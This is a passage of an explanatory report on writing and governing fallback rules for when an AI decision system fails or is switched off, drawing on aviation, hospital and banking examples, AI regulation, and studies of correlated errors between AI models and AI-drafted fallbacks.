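It was hard for pilots to decide whether to start the emergency manoeuvre. Air France had split the procedure for lost speed readings into this manoeuvre, which pilots performed from memory, and a longer procedure that they read. The manoeuvre was for cases in which the conduct of the flight was "dangerously affected". In 2008, after several incidents, Airbus told Air France that the memory actions were for situations that compromised safety, and that safety was not compromised in cruise. Pilots who had just lost their speed readings therefore had to judge how much danger they were in. If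 they skipped the manoeuvre, the longer procedure had no reminder to switch off the automatic systems. On flight 447, the flight director stayed on, and its bars may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

The procedure's title was also a problem. The BEA examined accounts of 17 similar events and found that crews had rarely used the procedure. Some pilots were sure the speeds were wrong and did not think a page headed "unreliable airspeed" applied to them. Air France's French title, "IAS douteuse", means "doubtful airspeed" and can be read the same way. In the pilots' forum thread *AF447 wreckage found*, a pilot of smaller Airbuses wrote that there was no procedure for unreliable airspeed in the cruise, and then gave the 5-degree setting for flight above 10,000 feet. A title that describes what the pilot can see, such as "Speed readings drop or disagree", would be less open to interpretation.

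People can also remember a number but use it in the wrong situation. The BEA suggested that the pilot may have been aiming for 12.5 degrees, a figure from the stall procedure for take-off. It is safer to print each number beside the situation it applies to and to ask people to memorise as few numbers as possible.

Better wording might not have saved the aircraft. The pilot pulled the nose up within seconds, before anyone could have opened a handbook. The crew had practised the procedure only in a simulated take-off, without the stream of messages they saw that night, none of which identified the speed sensors as the cause. In the similar events that the BEA studied, crews could usually do without the procedure. Still, when so many crews leave a procedure unused, the people who wrote it should look for faults in its wording as well as in the pilots' actions.

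### Do checklists help in a crisis?

*Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013) measured how much a good page of instructions helps, whereas accidents show only how a page can fail. Seventeen operating-room teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals faced 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and air in the bloodstream. Each team handled a randomly assigned half of its crises with checklists and the rest from memory. The researchers compared each team with itself, so a strong team could not make the checklists look better than they were.

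Becker's ASC, a trade publication for surgery centres, reported that teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Nearly all participants (97%) said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

The teams knew they were in a trial, and the researchers counted steps rather than patients saved. The crises also had established treatments. A rule for replacing an AI may have much weaker evidence behind its steps, and if those steps are wrong, a clear layout will only make people more likely to follow them.

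### Readable rules and unnoticed errors

One argument for written rules is that people who understand a rule can notice when it gives a silly answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model, which used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its answers. The models gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

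People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's answer for a new flat, but they did not follow its advice any more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting it than people who saw only the answer. The researchers thought this was probably because the extra information overloaded them.

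Estimating the price of a flat from a screen is very different from nursing a patient, and an experienced nurse knows much more that would help in questioning a rule. The result is still a reason not to rely on staff to spot bad answers just because the rule is short. The rule's author can print the cases it handles badly on the card. For a score that uses breathing rate, one line might be "Do not score a patient on a ventilator. Ask the intensive-care doctor."

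### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose that a hospital's plan for losing its patient-deterioration AI consists of the words "use clinical judgement and escalate as needed". Nobody could disagree with this, and nobody could tell from it whom to ring. Here is an invented replacement for a ward of 24 patients, using the points score from the previous section, in which 4 points or more call for a check:

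1. If the alert screen is blank, or the nurse in charge has switched it off, start this card.
2. Score every patient now and every four hours.
3. If a patient scores 4 or more, ring the ward doctor on 4410 and ask for a visit within 30 minutes.
4. If a patient worries you at any lower score, make the same call.
5. If the doctor does not answer within two minutes, or has not come after 30, ring the emergency team on 2222.
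6. If more than three patients are waiting for the doctor, ring the site manager on 4400 and ask for a second doctor.
7. If the alerts are still off after 12 hours, ask the site manager whether to continue.
8. Stop when the nurse in charge confirms that the alerts are working.

"Use clinical judgement" gave no condition for acting, so two nurses could look at the same patient and reasonably disagree. The score gives them a common starting point, and under the fourth line a nurse's concern is still enough reason to call.

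"Escalate" could mean telling a colleague, writing a note or calling the emergency team. The new *action* is to phone the doctor with a specific request, so the doctor also knows what the nurse expects.

The phrase "as needed" set no limits, so the card now limits how long a patient waits, how many patients one doctor covers and how long the ward runs without the AI. The limit of three patients per doctor is based on an assumed 15 minutes per visit. The doctor can see the first patient at once, the second after 15 minutes and the third after 30, but would reach a fourth too late. Nurses also need enough time to do the scoring. At two minutes a patient, one round takes a nurse 48 minutes. If a trial shows that scoring takes five minutes a patient, a round will take two hours, and the ward will need either more staff or less frequent scoring.

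The original had no *contact*. The card gives a role and a phone number instead of a name, because a named person may be on holiday. Whoever holds the role must carry the phone. If the phones use the same network as the AI, one fault could disable both, so the card would also need another way to reach the doctor.

### The objection that tight wording discourages judgement

Some professionals worry that exact instructions teach people to follow the page instead of looking at the situation, and that staff will fear blame if they depart from it. US Airways 1549 gives this objection some support, because strictly following the printed order would have been worse. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the aircraft's auxiliary generator almost immediately, although the crew never got as far as that step in the checklist. The generator kept the electrical power on and the flight controls working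 normally. The NTSB listed the crew's decision-making among the reasons people survived.

The operating-room trial cannot settle the matter because the researchers counted every missed step as a failure, even if skipping it was sensible.

Vague wording also causes problems. The phrase "dangerously affected" left the Air France pilots to assess the danger just after they had lost some of the information they needed. It is better to ask people for judgements they are in a position to make. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey, which the score does not measure, but she has no special insight into how many patients the doctor can visit in half an hour.

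The card can also make it easier to depart from the rule by calling the doctor than by not calling. A nurse who calls about a patient with 2 points may waste 15 minutes of the doctor's time, so she needs nobody's permission. If she decides not to call about a patient with 5 points, the patient could die, so the hospital might require a second nurse to agree and one of them to write down the reason. In an emergency that the card does not cover, she should ring 2222 without scoring the patient first.

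## Who writes the rules and who may invoke them

Writing the ward card required knowing the doctor's phone number, how long a visit takes and how many patients one doctor can see. It also required the authority to let the nurse in charge switch off the AI without asking. Few people in a large organisation have both the knowledge and the authority.

### Four possible authors

Front-line staff, a central safety or compliance office, the AI's vendor, a regulator, or a professional body could write the fallback rules. They know different things, and their interests differ when the AI is off.

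| Author | What it knows | What it may miss | What it gains or loses while the AI is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do the work | Which facts, tools and colleagues are available at 3 a.m. | Rare failures, and effects on other sites | More work, but more control over decisions |
| Central safety or compliance office | The law, and incidents at every site | Local equipment, staffing and habits | Blame if someone gets hurt, but none of the extra work |
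| Vendor | Which inputs the AI needs and how it tends to fail | How each customer works without the product | Income and reputation |
| Regulator or professional body | Incidents across the industry | Differences between sites | No sales to lose, but criticism after an accident |

A central office sees more of the rare failures. If each of a bank's 40 payment centres has a serious AI failure once in ten years, an analyst at one centre may never have worked through one, but the office will see about four a year. However, the office does not do the extra checking, so it has little reason to limit the number of checks.

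Vendors know their products better than they know their customers' circumstances. Airbus understood the A320's engines, but its checklist for losing both assumed a higher altitude than US Airways 1549 ever reached. A vendor also has a commercial reason to recommend narrow conditions for invoking the fallback, a quick return to its product, or its own older model as the replacement.

The vendor's technical knowledge is still essential. Under a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, when one company substantially modifies another's high-risk system, the original company will generally have to tell the other about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty will apply no earlier than December 2027, but a customer could already ask for the same information in its contract.

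A regulator can spot a pattern that no single site would notice, and it can act quickly, as the NRC did within days of Three Mile Island. But it has to write for every site, so it is better at setting minimum requirements than at writing the steps. The people who will carry out the steps should write them with the central office. AI could help them with a draft, provided the steps stay independent of the system they replace.

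### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, the job as managers and manuals describe it, from *work as done*, the job as people carry it out. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reviews several studies of this gap. In one, the anthropologist Julian Orr watched photocopier technicians diagnose difficult faults by improvising and by swapping "war stories" about cases that the official documents left out. A rule writer who had read only those documents would not have known how the technicians diagnosed such faults.

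The gap can be fatal in an emergency. A fire that broke out in a flat in London's Grenfell Tower on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. National guidance for blocks of flats assumed that walls, floors and doors would contain a fire in the flat where it started, so residents elsewhere should normally stay put. At Grenfell, combustible cladding carried the fire up the outside of the building, but the London Fire Brigade did not drop the advice to stay put until 2.47 a.m., nearly two hours after the first emergency call.

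The Grenfell Tower inquiry's first report, in 2019, concluded that commanders should have decided to evacuate the building between 1.30 and 1.50, and that this would probably have saved lives. The brigade had no plan for evacuating the tower and had not trained its commanders to recognise when a building needed evacuating. Staying put is sound advice in a building that stops fires from spreading. The central authors could not inspect every tower, so someone with local knowledge had to check whether their assumption held and prepare in case it did not.

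A bank's central office faces the same difficulty with 40 payment centres. Li and Zhao propose a way to collect the exceptions that experienced staff know about. Staff write down a condition in which a rule works and a real case in which it failed, then look for the one difference that explains the failure. Suppose that holding first payments over £5,000 overnight usually works, but a customer once lost a house because of the hold. The difference was a completion deadline that afternoon, so staff add the question "Does this payment have a deadline today?" to the card. If the analyst cannot tell, she rings the customer.

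Li and Zhao developed the method for instructing AI systems and offer it for others to test. People working from an unfamiliar card need the same exceptions, but a card has room for only the most important ones.

### Standard rules and local rules

Standard rules help people who work at more than one site. In 2005, a nurse at a Pennsylvania hospital put a yellow wristband on a patient to show that staff should not use that arm for needles or blood-pressure readings. Yellow had that meaning at another hospital where the nurse worked, but at this one it meant "do not resuscitate". When the patient's heart stopped, the team nearly withheld treatment. Either colour code would have worked if both hospitals had used it.

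Fairness is another reason to standardise. If one payment centre holds transfers over £5,000 and another holds those over £10,000, a £7,000 transfer will be held at the first but not the second. Different rules also make auditing harder, because a difference in results could come from the rules, the staff or the customers. In US federal AI policy, according to the think tank FAS, giving agencies more discretion has made consistent implementation harder.

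However, a uniform rule can require more checks than a site can carry out. Suppose that each hour a large payment centre receives 200 first payments over £5,000 and can check 300, while a small centre receives 90 and can check only 60. If both must check every first payment over £5,000, the small centre's queue grows by 30 payments an hour. If 50 of its 90 payments are over £10,000, a £10,000 limit would let it keep up.

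The small centre's staff would probably suggest raising the limit. The central office can see that the large centre has time for 100 more checks an hour. Sending 30 of the small centre's payments there each hour would keep the same limit for every customer. This works only if the link between the centres keeps working during the failure, so the small centre still needs permission to raise its limit when the link is down.

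### A central floor with local steps

American nuclear plants combined central and local authorship after Three Mile Island. Owners of the same make of reactor worked together on generic technical guidelines, and each plant turned these into procedures for its own control room. An organisation with several sites can do something similar by fixing a few requirements centrally and leaving the rest to each site. For the bank, the division might be:

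| The same everywhere | For each site to settle |
|---|---|
| Hold any first payment over £10,000 until a person has checked it | A lower limit, down to £5,000, if there are enough analysts |
| Any analyst may start the fallback | Whom to ring, and who covers nights and holidays |
| A manager must review the fallback after 12 hours | Which manager, and how the next shift finds out |
| Record every held payment and the reason for releasing it | Where staff keep the forms, and who collects them |

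The left-hand column sets minimum protections, which a site can add to but not remove. It should be short, because if the central office also fixes the order of every phone call, it is again guessing about rooms it has never seen.

A manager and an analyst at each site should sign the finished card. The manager signs to confirm that the site has the staff and equipment the card requires, and the analyst signs to confirm that she has walked through the steps with the AI off. If either refuses to sign, the central office has to supply what is missing, change the floor, or stop using the AI for that decision at that site.

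Some sites will need exceptions. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets out a process for granting them that other organisations could copy. Only an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one of the memo's minimum safeguards, and that officer must give written reasons, confirm each year that the waiver is still valid, and publish a summary. The memo also requires a reviewer who took no part in developing the AI to look for gaps in the impact assessment. That reviewer could also review the fallback.

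### Who may switch the AI off

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. The neighbouring Claymore platform kept pumping oil into a pipeline the two shared, which helped feed the fire. Claymore's manager was reluctant to stop production before speaking to managers ashore.

Someone who suspects an AI may face a similar choice. Stopping it has an immediate cost that colleagues can see, while the harm from leaving it on may happen to people elsewhere. The authority to switch it off should therefore belong to somebody who is always on duty and can see at least some of the triggers. Starting the fallback should also be easier than ending it:

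| Decision | Who decides | Who only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Start the fallback in one team | Any analyst on duty | Colleagues |
| Start it across the bank | The duty manager for payments | IT security and the central safety office |
| Continue beyond 12 hours | The head of payments | Analysts, the duty manager and the vendor |
| Return to the AI after a loss of trust | The head of payments and the central safety office, jointly | IT security and the vendor |

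IT security can investigate whether an intruder has altered the model, but it should not be able to delay an urgent switch to the fallback rules while it investigates. The vendor can report that it has found and fixed a fault, but someone else should decide when its product returns. Call-centre staff may be the first to hear about a new kind of fraud but cannot see the payment queue, so they need the duty manager's number and a promise that someone will answer.

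The head of payments decides how long the fallback lasts because they are responsible for both fraud losses and late payments. A manager responsible only for delays would tend to bring the AI back too soon, and one responsible only for fraud might leave the fallback running for weeks. At the 12-hour review, the head of payments can extend the fallback, find more analysts, or switch to a plan for a longer period without the AI.

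The rule also has to cover what happens if nobody holds the review. If the AI came back automatically after 12 hours, a distrusted system would return to service just because a manager was too busy to review it. It is safer to leave the fallback in force and have the duty manager ring the next most senior person. Hospitals divide these roles differently because a doctor or nurse may have to act before any manager can answer.

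### When a switch-off proves needless

In the earlier example, a needless switch cost the bank £20,000 and a day with a faulty model cost it £380,000, so switching was worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault was above 5%. If analysts switch at exactly that threshold, 19 of every 20 switches will prove needless. If the bank treats each needless switch as a mistake, it will be punishing analysts for following its own rule.

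The same formula shows how blame changes an analyst's decision. Someone who expects equal blame for a needless switch and a missed fault will wait until the chance of a fault reaches 50%. Missed faults are often hard to trace to one person, so a needless switch may bring more blame. If it brings four times as much, the analyst will wait until the chance reaches

4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

If there is a 30% chance of a fault, leaving the AI on for the day costs the bank an average of £114,000 (0.3 × £380,000). Switching to the fallback rules costs an average of £14,000 (0.7 × £20,000) in needless disruption. An analyst who waits to avoid blame therefore costs the bank an average of £100,000 more than one who switches.

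The bank should promise in writing that nobody will face discipline for switching off the AI in good faith, even if the AI turns out to have been working correctly. A reviewer should judge the decision by what the analyst could see when she made it. The cost of switching off the AI should come out of a central budget, since a team that misses its monthly target because of one false alarm will hesitate the next time.

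The promise cannot cover every decision to switch off the model. A dishonest analyst might turn off the fraud model to let an accomplice's payment through, so the bank needs to know who switched it off and when. But Li and Zhao warn that lasting records that attach names to failures can discourage people from speaking honestly about what went wrong. The bank could keep a restricted log with names for fraud investigators and write up the lessons separately, without names.

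Removing names does little on a three-person night shift, where everyone knows who did it. How managers behaved after the last false alarm will probably matter more. American aviation goes further by giving people a reason to report. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

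### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in measures for human oversight, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to decide "not to use the high-risk AI system" in a particular situation, and to halt it "in a safe state". Under *Article 15*, a provider can make a system more robust through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so these plans are optional.

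The European Commission's *Article 26* page says the deployer must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the deployer has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, it "shall suspend the use of that system" and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This standard requires much less than proof, so the law may have required a suspension that later turns out to be unnecessary. That is a good reason not to punish the person who ordered it.

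These three articles do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system whose type and model are already on the market by the relevant date gets a grace period as long as its design stays the same.

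The amendments did not change the wording of the three articles, but they allow the Commission to limit the requirements of Articles 14 and 15 for some products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. They also move AI in machinery to separate rules. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. These duties would not apply to the bank's fraud model, because the Act does not treat detecting financial fraud as a high-risk use. Banks must separately plan for computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.

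Vought's memo gives American federal agencies binding instructions for *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If such a system performs poorly, agencies "must have a plan to discontinue its use" until they have fixed the problem. They had until April 2026 to document minimum safeguards, and they must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. They must also provide "an appropriate fail-safe", but only where this is practicable and consistent with existing agency practices.

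*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memo and its Biden-era predecessor to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. One of the blueprint's five principles was "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". The current memo keeps human review and appeals for people affected by a decision, but does not explain how an agency should keep making decisions after it discontinues the AI. An agency can also obtain a waiver if a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which is easier to argue the more the agency depends on its AI.

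The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions, including pre-employment screening. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that AI that only supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that follows this advice would not need a plan for discontinuing such a tool under the memo, even if its recruiters had come to rely on it.

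The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use, with responsibilities "assigned and understood". Another item, reproduced by the compliance publisher The Art of Service, calls for a system that "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

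None of these texts requires a particular person to write the fallback. An EU provider must make it possible to stop the system, and a deployer must suspend a risky one, but neither article assigns anyone to write instructions for what staff should do next. The American duties fall on agencies as a whole. NIST's framework comes closest, because somebody must be responsible for disengaging the AI, though that person need not prepare the replacement. Vought's memo requires a signature from the person who accepts the risk of each high-impact use. An agency could tell that official not to sign until someone has attached a written fallback.

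## Whether a fallback drafted by AI is still independent

An official who needs a written fallback before signing can get one from a language model in under a minute. The draft may be better organised than what a busy manager would write, but it may also contain the same mistake as the AI it replaces. How much that matters depends on why the AI failed or was withdrawn.

In an outage, the fallback only has to be accurate enough on its own. A rule that gets 5% of cases wrong does the same harm whether or not the AI would have got those cases wrong too. When people remove an AI for making mistakes, shared errors matter much more, because the rule needs to avoid those same mistakes.

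### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a bank's fraud model is wrong on 2% of payments and its written fallback rule is wrong on 5%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of payments. If the rule is instead wrong on 40% of the payments that the model gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%.

| Out of 10,000 payments | Independent errors | Shared errors |
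|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Rule wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| AI errors that the rule would put right | 190 | 120 |

The rule's own error rate is 5% in both columns, so a bank that tested only the rule could not tell the two situations apart. It would notice the difference once the AI developed a fault. Suppose a new kind of fraud raises the AI's errors from 200 to 2,000, and the rule still gets 40% of them wrong. On payments that the AI gets right, the rule errs about 4.3% of the time (420 out of 9,800). Its total is now

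0.40 × 2,000 + 0.043 × 8,000 ≈ 1,140

This is an error rate of about 11%, more than twice what the bank measured. An independent rule would still make about 500 errors. Switching to the rule is worthwhile in both cases, but it helps the bank much less if the errors overlap.

Overlap also makes past errors harder to find and correct. The bank can apply the rule to past payments and re-examine those where the rule's decision differs from the AI's. An independent rule would miss 10 of the original 200 errors this way, while the overlapping one would miss 80.

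Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two decision-makers are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The second term is the covariance, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the bank's case it is 0.7 percentage points, a correlation of about 0.23. Because both error rates are small, even this low correlation makes joint errors eight times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Sha's reliability figures for the Simplex design left out the covariance term.

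Engineers who work on physical safety equipment often use a simpler measure, the *beta factor*. They split a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part that also disables its partner, βλ. Suppose each of two gas detectors fails to respond one time in 100. Both would fail one time in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but about one time in 640 with a β of 15%. For the bank, about ten of the 80 shared errors would happen by chance. The other 70 are roughly a third of the AI's errors, which is a very high beta factor by engineering standards.

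Engineers have tended to set β too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20% for equipment types that an industry handbook had put at 5% to 7%. The number of shared failures also varied widely between installations, so an average is a poor estimate for any one site.

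*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software by looking for the *coupling mechanism*, which is whatever lets one cause disable several components at once. An organisation can look for coupling mechanisms between an AI-drafted rule and the AI. The two might share a model, a data feed, a set of background documents or a manager who approved both.

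### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from software, because researchers can test a program on a million cases and know the right answer to each. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best when the teams make different mistakes.

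Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

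In a million simulated cases, six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared mistakes came from unclear wording in the specification. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of them.

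Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three, which is about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once in a million cases instead of 40 times. An organisation that multiplies two error rates can therefore be far too optimistic, even when the people who wrote the two systems never spoke to each other.

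### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed in the 1980s. Some cases are harder than others. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen author gets a particular case wrong, then for two authors who work separately

P(both wrong) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

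Suppose that a tenth of payments are hard and authors of fraud rules get 41% of them wrong, but they get only 1% of the rest wrong. Each author's average error rate is 5%. Two authors who have never met will both be wrong on

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.7%

of payments, compared with 0.25% if every payment were equally difficult. One author's mistake is evidence that the payment was a hard one, which makes a mistake by the other author more likely.

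An organisation can reduce the overlap in errors by choosing authors who find different cases hard. A model trained on last year's payments may miss a fraud that began last week, while a call-centre worker who has just spoken to three victims may recognise it. If the cases that are hard for the AI are easy for the person, their errors could overlap even less than independent errors would. Littlewood and colleagues show this is possible in theory, but they doubt anyone could justify assuming it in a real project.

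### The same test with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI systems that write software. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million test cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

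Most of the faulty programs mishandled two clauses of the specification, which required them to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Some programs also failed because the specification was unclear about how to measure an angle.

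Using a different agent system made only a small difference. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) among pairs from different systems.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same cases. Voting removed almost all the mistakes made by individual programs but not the one they shared. It also protected against an exceptionally bad program, since the worst one failed 10,469 times on its own.

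Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covering 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so an organisation is unlikely to get an independent fallback by rewording its prompt.

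The programs' failures overlapped more on boundary cases, such as the largest input the problem allowed. That is a bad sign for fallback rules, because people often need them in unusual conditions. Combining models also did not beat choosing a good one. The most reliable pair of models scored 97%, while the better model in that pair scored 98% alone.

### Whether a different model helps

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues (2025) also reported that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

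Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite on programming problems, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues tested whether programs failed on the same tests more often than chance would predict.

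*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different suppliers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Six leading models together provided about as much evidence as two independent judges would. The correlation between a leading model and a less accurate open one was only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore add more to a review than a second leading one, though more of its objections will be mistaken.

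Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that none of them solved. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and 17 problems are too few to estimate precisely how often all models fail. But if every available model misses a gap in a fallback rule, consulting more of them will not reveal it.

Legal questions are closer to written rules than mathematical ones are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. The majority often outvoted the models that were right, so someone reviewing a rule should check an objection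 even if only one model raises it.

Gorbett and colleagues warn against expecting too much from a change of supplier. They tested 15 open models on true and false statements and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

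These models made many errors, so much of their overlap was due to chance, which using different models cannot remove. With the bank's much lower error rates, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint errors from 1.2% to 0.9% of payments, a cut of about a quarter. Using a different model therefore helps more when the AI and the rule are both fairly accurate.

### From programs to written rules

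None of these experiments compared an AI decision system with a written rule. A fraud model trained on payment records and a language model that drafts a rule have learned from different material, so their errors may overlap less than those of two language models. Any overlap is more likely to come from the material staff give the language model. If they supply a list of frauds that the old system caught, the new rule will concentrate on the same ones. The overlap is probably greatest when the same language model makes the decisions and drafts the fallback.

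Written rules do share one weakness with programs, in that every author works from the same description of the problem. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote the same reactor-protection program. When the researchers compared the programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification. In another experiment, the specification caused 12 of the 104 initial faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after testing. The tests found most of the other faults but missed most of these, perhaps because test designers work from the same specification.

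If a hospital's plan for losing its patient-deterioration AI never mentions patients on ventilators, three models given that plan may all produce a rule that scores those patients by their breathing rate. Bishop calls this danger "high conformity to the wrong specification" and suggests using protection systems that work in different ways instead of more versions of one system. For the bank, ringing the customer works differently because it draws on information that neither the fraud model nor a payment threshold contains. The call helps only if staff take the phone number from a source that a fraudster could not have changed.

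A fallback rule is also much smaller than a program. The ward score described earlier has four yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in only 16 ways. Ten of these combinations lead to a check. A nurse could review all 16 in a few minutes, whether a person or an AI wrote the rule. This would not be practical for a rule with 20 conditions, which have more than a million combinations.

### What reviewers catch

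A common safeguard is to have a person approve the AI's draft. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a reviewer is likely to miss. In its randomised experiment, 2,784 people each saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse-gas figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was right. The researchers had planted the errors.

| Type of error | Share that people caught |
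|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but applying them required some understanding of the subject. Similarly, a manager checking an AI-drafted ward card would probably spot an impossible phone extension but might not notice that the breathing rate limit came from a children's chart.

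Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Participants who had to supply the correct figure for each error they reported reported fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference.

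These participants were online workers who spent about a minute on each table, and a payments analyst would know far more about payments. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we cannot tell whether the suggestions made people less accurate. But expertise does not solve the problem. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary-care doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients missed about two-thirds of the errors that the researchers had planted.

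Reviewing a fallback rule is harder than either task in one respect, because the rule's worst fault may be something it leaves out. Every figure in the emissions study was on the screen, but someone reading a fluent draft sees only the emergencies that the AI included.

### The case for AI drafts

A rule written by people may not be independent either, because people can share the AI's errors. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes as each other without using AI, and a manager who has watched an AI's decisions for five years may have learned to look for the same signs of fraud.

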